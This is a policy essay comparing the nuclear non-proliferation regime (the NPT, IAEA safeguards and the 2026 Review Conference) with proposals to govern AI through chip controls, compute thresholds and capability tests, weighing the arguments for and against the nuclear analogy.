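Brazil accepted the main inspection duty of the NPT seven years before it joined the treaty in 1998, on equal terms with Argentina, whose restraint it wanted in return. The two countries had been rivals with unsafeguarded enrichment programmes. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Later that year both countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which put all the two countries' nuclear material under international safeguards as well.

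Brazil still refuses the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997 after inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A state that adopts it must report much more about its nuclear industry and research, and must give inspectors short-notice access to places where it has declared no nuclear material. In May 2026 Brazil (2026) told the treaty's Review Conference that such protocols are voluntary and must not be a condition for exercising treaty rights. It argued that its two layers of inspection already give credible assurance.

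The dispute matters in practice because Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine. It says the vessel will carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. Since 2022 it has been negotiating special procedures with the IAEA and ABACC that would let inspectors confirm, without seeing secret parts of the design, that no fuel has gone missing.

India never joined the NPT. After its 1974 nuclear test, it spent more than three decades largely cut off from foreign reactors and fuel, and built its own. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, adopt an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and the reactors it had set aside for military use.

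The United States pressed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of non-proliferation agreements, since major powers have reasons to supply friendly states and overlook their breaches. Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the treaty and tested weapons in 1998, received no exemption. India's success is therefore a poor guide for a smaller country. It took thirty-four years and depended on a large market and a change in American strategy.

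The settlements also show that unfairness alone did not prevent agreement once a country had got enough of what else it wanted. Brazil wanted a trustworthy neighbour and better access to technology, and it joined the treaty in 1998 even though the terms were as unequal as they had been thirty years earlier. India wanted nuclear supplies without having to give up its weapons, and it opened its civilian plants to inspection although the five recognised nuclear powers had not disarmed. But the grievance has outlasted both settlements, and it makes each new inspection duty harder to negotiate.

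### Why most states signed

The NPT now has 191 parties. One explanation is that they signed to get nuclear technology. In *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech he gave to an IAEA conference as a US assistant secretary of state, Ford (2018) said that the non-proliferation system makes it safe to share nuclear science. He listed dozens of projects, including cancer clinics in Honduras and Uruguay, groundwater mapping across the Sahel and the eradication of the tsetse fly from the Tanzanian island of Unguja.

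These projects were useful but probably too small to decide a country's security policy. According to Ford, the United States had voluntarily contributed $374 million to peaceful nuclear work through the IAEA since 2010, or roughly $42 million a year, for projects around the world. It gave more to technical cooperation this way than the next eleven donors combined. The IAEA also helps members that have not joined the NPT, such as Pakistan, where Ford's list includes a food-testing laboratory, so a government did not have to give up the bomb to get this aid.

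Alliances and pressure explain more, at least for the countries best able to build nuclear weapons. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, leading scholars have argued that the United States considered non-proliferation as important as rebuilding Europe and the Cold War balance of power. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, and both joined the treaty under American protection. Rauf (2026) reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that NATO governments still argue that, without the American guarantee, some allies might decide to acquire nuclear weapons.

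American pressure would have achieved less if Moscow had been offering better terms. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union expected a wave of new nuclear states and tacitly worked together to prevent it. A 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues compares this cooperation with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the study's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from preventing more states from getting nuclear weapons.

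The superpowers' shared interest explains why the treaty was created better than it explains why all the other countries signed. Ireland, which belonged to no alliance, had campaigned for such a treaty since the late 1950s. Most developing countries had no prospect of building a bomb and could only gain if their neighbours promised not to build one. India was unusual because it was able to build a bomb, faced a nuclear-armed rival and had no security guarantee.

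A paper from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, argues that superpower cooperation on non-proliferation has broken down in recent years, partly because three powers now compete instead of two. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that states such as Ukraine may seek nuclear technology for themselves as the old guarantees weaken.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members review it about every five years. Their latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. The United States insisted on a sentence ruling out nuclear weapons for Iran. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the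 draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) treats the conflict over Iran as the main cause of the failure, but adds that something else might have caused it anyway. Rauf, a former IAEA official, regards Iran as the trigger but blames the nuclear powers' refusal to accept new disarmament commitments. The successive drafts partly support his view. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, despite their other disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments.

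The last draft still mentioned the duty under Article VI to pursue disarmament. But according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), it no longer said that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. It also lacked criticism of growing arsenals and a call to replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which had expired in February. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compares two earlier drafts. The first urged the nuclear powers to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, including the lowest feasible levels of alert, while the next only asked them to "explore voluntary measures".

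The closest that non-nuclear states came to a gain was a proposal to make nuclear-weapon states more accountable. The draft Elbahtimy examined would have given each nuclear-weapon state a session at future conferences to answer questions about its record, some submitted in advance. Rauf says the final version moved these discussions behind closed doors, and the conference adopted neither version. Brazil had asked members to reaffirm the disarmament commitments of 2000 and 2010, which it said were "not historical footnotes". According to Rauf, the United States said in its closing remarks that the treaty's name referred to non-proliferation, not disarmament.

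The conference also reached no agreement on Article IV, because the section on peaceful uses was part of the draft it failed to adopt. Earlier, Brazil had called the right to peaceful nuclear energy "neither conditional nor derivative" and warned against using safety and security requirements as preconditions for access. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

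### What would replace disarmament and protection in an AI agreement

The NPT's cut-off date permanently excluded other countries from its privileged group, and NPT+ would likewise keep most countries out for as long as the agreement lasted. Under the chip agreement that Belfield proposes, a country's exclusion could end once it complied. But he also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would do the largest training runs. A country outside the alliance could then follow every rule and still have no part in building the most capable models.

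It is less clear how much a country would lose by being excluded from AI than from nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. A country limited to last year's models could still use them for most purposes. Countries might therefore accept a modest delay in getting AI, though some refused a permanent ban on nuclear weapons. But because AI's value rises gradually, an excluded country can always gain a little by cheating, and no test or date marks the point at which it has broken out.

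Leading AI states would need to offer something in place of Article VI. The obvious candidate is a limit on their own AI development. It would need deadlines and inspection, because the 2026 conference showed how easily nuclear powers can dilute a promise that lacks them. Scher and colleagues go furthest, proposing a ban that would also bind the United States and China. The precedents are discouraging, since Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no substitute for it. Britain, for example, could give up biological weapons because its analysts thought they added almost nothing to the hydrogen bomb.

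Once more warheads brought little advantage, it was easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals. If each improvement in AI continues to bring an advantage, leading states will have less reason to stop improving it.

Countries that gave up advanced AI would also want protection from those that kept it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that security guarantees may be needed alongside economic compensation, to calm fears of falling behind. A guarantor could promise to help defend hospitals, banks and power grids against AI-assisted cyberattacks. India found the security assurances of 1968 too vague, and a promise like this could easily be vaguer. It would also be harder to believe than a nuclear guarantee, because the victim may not know who attacked it, and the guarantor could not show its cyber weapons without making them useless.

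The two leading AI powers would probably have to agree first. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, think a multilateral bargain is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI means and see a benefit in restraint. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich says in Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments built the nuclear system from the instruments they could agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones.

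### What developing countries ask for, and what suppliers offer

Indian leaders have asked for access to AI more than for limits on it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, and that computing power, talent, data and money were most lacking in the global South. His government rents out more than 38,000 AI chips to Indian researchers and companies at subsidised prices. In November 2025, India's technology ministry issued AI governance guidelines that favour responsible innovation over cautionary restraint, other things being equal.

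Brazil's government also plans to spend about 23 billion reais on AI by 2028, including on a large supercomputer. It has shown more interest than India in binding rules at home, and its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would regulate AI systems according to their risk. In July 2025 both countries joined a statement on AI by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The statement called for a central role for the UN, fairer access to the technology for developing countries and respect for each country's right to make its own rules. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. None of these governments offered to forgo advanced AI in exchange for access.

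The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have formally ranked buyers of advanced chips. It would have let eighteen close allies import them freely and capped sales to most other countries, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy). In July 2025 the administration adopted a programme to export complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. Its AI Action Plan offered these to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, so the condition was alignment with Washington rather than acceptance of safety inspections.

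China made a competing offer the same month, when Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims would include sharing technology. Chinese companies also publish capable open-weight models, which anyone may download without signing an agreement.

With the United States and China competing for customers, neither can easily demand what the United States and the Soviet Union demanded together in 1968. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that states and companies that want to sell to excluded countries will gradually weaken any non-proliferation agreement. A government that disliked American conditions could buy from China instead, or use China's offer to negotiate better terms from the United States. Brazil tried something similar in 1975 when it turned to West Germany for nuclear technology, but the United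 States could still put pressure on West Germany because it was an ally, and it has no such leverage over China.

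## Whether chips and models can be controlled as uranium is

Competition between suppliers weakens a bargain. Any bargain also needs something that suppliers can withhold and inspectors can count. In the nuclear case, that is fissile material. Most of the AI proposals would use advanced chips instead.

### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

Safeguards are largely bookkeeping. A plant's operator records the nuclear material that arrives and leaves, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the reports by counting items, taking samples and examining seals and camera footage. For each accounting period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

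material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be exactly zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, but it rarely is at a plant that handles powders or liquids, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a discrepancy matters.

The IAEA uses a measure called the significant quantity, which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 1.5 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent.

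The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb components, assuming everything else was ready. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The more quickly a state could use a material, the more often inspectors need to check it. Inspectors also have to allow for tricks, such as borrowing material from another plant during an inspection or replacing fuel assemblies with dummies.

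Money and politics influence these figures too. Moore notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds.

### What a chip count would measure

Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium, since each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But a chip is a machine rather than a material like uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. In that comparison, the trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium. A chip count would therefore show how much AI a country could train in a given time. The closest nuclear equivalent is breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could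 enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity for 90 days. The chip then contributes:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield would begin extra scrutiny, needs about 32,000 such chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, needs about 320. A developer willing to wait a year could do either run with a quarter as many chips.

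| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year | Most sites that a million chips could equip for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 31 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 310 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 79 | 3,100 |

The last column is an upper limit, because companies keep most of their chips in large data centres, but each tenfold cut in the threshold still allows ten times as many places to hide a forbidden run. A site with 32,000 chips needs a large industrial building and a large power supply, while 320 chips fit in forty ordinary AI servers in a single room. The draft agreement would begin monitoring at 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size needs only four chips.

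Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. A data centre might be used for the 90 days to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

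Any threshold for chips would also need frequent revision. The IAEA still uses the uranium figures from its first safeguards glossary, published in 1980. But if training methods become three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take about 3,600 in two years. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

### The case for controlling chips

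Advocates of chip controls argue that compute is easier to control than the other two things AI needs, algorithms and data. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal. Compute requires physical equipment that is expensive and hard to make. Sastry and colleagues add that large concentrations of compute can be detected and that the amount can be measured.

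The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. He expects international rules to cover only five to ten of the biggest AI companies. His argument assumes that better models will keep needing much more compute, and he acknowledges that more efficient algorithms would weaken it. Advances in distributed training, which splits a training run between sites, would also weaken it.

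In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asks whether inspectors could enforce an agreement based on chips. He reviewed the verification of non-proliferation treaties, US-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans, and found that the strongest system of each kind had no known major failure. He thinks verifying large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as verifying those nuclear agreements, perhaps through tamper-evident activity logs built into the chips. He roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear safeguards.

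Companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal secrets, but Baker notes that states overcame similar fears when they let inspectors work near sensitive centrifuge designs. Under the New START treaty, soft covers over the front ends of missiles let inspectors count the warheads without seeing how they were built. Baker's optimism depends on developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on starting a limited inspection system early so that governments can expand it later.

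Early nuclear safeguards inspectors checked the facilities that states declared and had little ability to find others. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to report secret plants and doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle on their own. Iraq proved the negotiators wrong by running part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. A chip registry would have the same weakness if it covered only declared data centres. The weakness would be harder to correct, because many nuclear inspection methods rely on radioactivity and chips give off none. Sastry and colleagues note that the lack of radioactivity also makes chips harder to detect at ports.

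### The case against

In a June 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the nuclear model misleads policymakers about AI. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition, but chips meet it less well because smugglers can move them, Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make them, and better software can partly make up for having fewer.

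AI is also a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Restricting AI therefore means giving up far more benefits, and most of the restricted uses are harmless. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI's strategic value rises gradually. They accept that superintelligence would be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven. They would prefer to build on bodies that manage widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

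Advocates of chip controls accept part of this. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to put dangerous abilities within reach of people using unregulated computers. They suggest that controls may affect when those abilities spread and to whom, but not whether they spread. Horowitz and Kahn likewise say that export controls buy time. The two sides differ mainly on how much that time is worth. Sastry and colleagues would use it to prepare defences, while Horowitz and Kahn think that trying to build an IAEA for AI takes effort away from more practical rules.

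### What had happened by late 2026

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but they were probably scattered among many buyers. The estimated range is wide partly because no one keeps the records needed to narrow it.

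China also makes its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He meant to show that this was a small number, and Huawei's chips were slower than Nvidia's best. But 200,000 is still about six times the number in the example above, and Chinese output has probably grown since.

Export controls therefore cannot keep China below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They might still keep it behind the leaders, whose training runs continue to grow. Belfield cites a projection that a run in 2030 could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, far more than smugglers could plausibly supply.

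Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the comparison with uranium, and Sastry and colleagues admit that these models have no obvious nuclear parallel. A published bomb design has rarely been enough to make a bomb, because the builder still needs fissile material. But anyone who downloads a published model avoids the cost of training it and needs far fewer chips to run it than training required.

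By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones, and American companies were releasing open-weight models too. Horowitz and Kahn had warned that chip controls would achieve less if open models became good enough for most business and military purposes. Open models are probably now good enough for much ordinary business use.

The argument that AI gains value by degrees may not hold for every ability. Overall usefulness could rise smoothly while a particular dangerous ability appears suddenly. For example, one model might always fail to break into a well-defended company network, and its successor might nearly always succeed.

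Counting chips to catch large training runs would not reveal an attack that used the successor, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. If open-weight models stayed only months behind in hacking too, people outside any agreement would soon have a similar ability.

On this evidence, Horowitz and Kahn are right that chip controls cannot stop AI from spreading. Controls could still delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities by some months, provided leading developers also protect their model weights. Nuclear safeguards aimed for a more lasting effect, but the delay would be useful if defenders repaired their systems in the meantime.

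### Three questions that decide whether non-proliferation could work

Emery-Xu and colleagues make the value of a non-proliferation agreement depend on three questions, none of which they thought anyone could yet answer.

Countries can get many of the benefits of AI by using models hosted by a supplier, without receiving the technology itself or the inputs that make it risky, but they then depend on that supplier. Whether chips can be controlled depends on how specialised they remain. Suppliers can restrict the processors used for advanced AI with tolerable economic harm if the rest of the economy can do without them, but if every hospital and factory comes to need the same chips, restricting them would be as disruptive as rationing electricity.

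Emery-Xu and colleagues next ask whether AI will produce weapons that can cause large-scale destruction and cannot be defended against. If so, they think it is probably imperative to keep those weapons in few hands, especially if individuals could use them. Hacking is an uncertain case, because a model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner close the gap. Biological weapons may be a clearer case, since protecting people from disease is harder than fixing software. They also warn that partial restrictions can backfire, because a threatened state with less compute may cut corners on safety to keep up.

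Finally, they ask whether the incentive to take dangerous risks will remain high as AI improves. In one scenario, developers learn to make one class of systems reliably do what they intend, and have little to gain from building anything riskier. Non-proliferation could then be enough to keep the world safe. In the other, a more powerful but riskier system is always worth having. Restricting AI to a few states would mean fewer states taking the risks, but those states would keep taking them, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think the leading states would then need limits too. Developers were still releasing more capable models every few weeks in late 2026, so the incentive had not levelled off.

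Highly destructive AI would make non-proliferation more necessary, but non-proliferation would be close to impossible if the same chips ran the whole economy.

### What an imperfect comparison is good for

Some researchers use the nuclear comparison without proposing to count chips. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear weapons: that established norms can slow proliferation, that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control, and that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures to be expected in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He considered promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate because of such accidents. He noted key differences between the two technologies but thought the lessons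 were still essential.

Maas's later review, *AI is Like…* (2023), collects 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a new form of electricity. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons directs attention to races between states and to proliferation, while comparing it to electricity directs attention to jobs, industry and who gets the benefits. Maas does not rank the analogies, but he warns that a proposal for an "IAEA for AI" carries unstated assumptions about which problems need an international body and whether governments could create one. The IAEA is also only one of many precedents. *International AI Institutions* (2023), by Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts proposals for such bodies into seven models, including building scientific consensus, coordinating regulation and enforcing restrictions.

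Hatz defends the nuclear comparison more directly. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She found that many did not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrowed concepts such as deterrence, some warned against repeating failures such as the Baruch Plan, and others used early proposals for international control to show that governments had once considered radical ideas. She thinks even learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

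Her sample favours that conclusion, because she included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Writers who had dismissed the comparison were less likely to qualify. Still, the chip example supports her conclusion. Treating chips as uranium suggests that inspectors should count them, but chips are more like centrifuges, so inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing and who holds the resulting models.

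### Where to draw the line

Critics say that AI has no natural boundary between peaceful and dangerous use. Historians reply that governments had to negotiate the nuclear boundary too. Gabrielle Hecht, in *Being Nuclear* (2012), shows that what counted as "nuclear" depended on politics and commerce as well as technology. The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, for example, left mines and ore-processing plants off the list of principal nuclear facilities. According to a history of the negotiations cited by Baker, major uranium and thorium producers opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing. The NPT also treated some nuclear explosions as peaceful, a category that few governments would defend today.

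This weakens the objection, but the nuclear negotiators still had an advantage because the physical properties of uranium don't change. They set the boundary for highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent, and a laboratory that tests a sample now will get the same result in thirty years. By contrast, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP will produce a much more capable model in 2028 than it did in 2024.

The if-then commitments that Hatz and her co-author propose would avoid this problem by basing the threshold on what a model can do. For example, governments could agree that if a model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, its developer must strengthen the model's security before training a more powerful one or releasing the weights.

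Belfield agrees that testing a model's abilities would be more direct than measuring compute, but he objects that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, by which time someone may have stolen it. A compute threshold gives earlier warning. Compute could determine which training runs need testing, and the test results could then determine whether those runs may continue. Baker gives an example in which a large training run would stop if the model's hacking ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark.

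Rival governments would still have to accept the result of the test. Inspectors from two countries can weigh the same plutonium and agree on how much there is, but a model's score depends on the tools it has, how hard the testers try and whether they set up the test correctly. A government that had to halt a training run because of a high score could dispute any of these.
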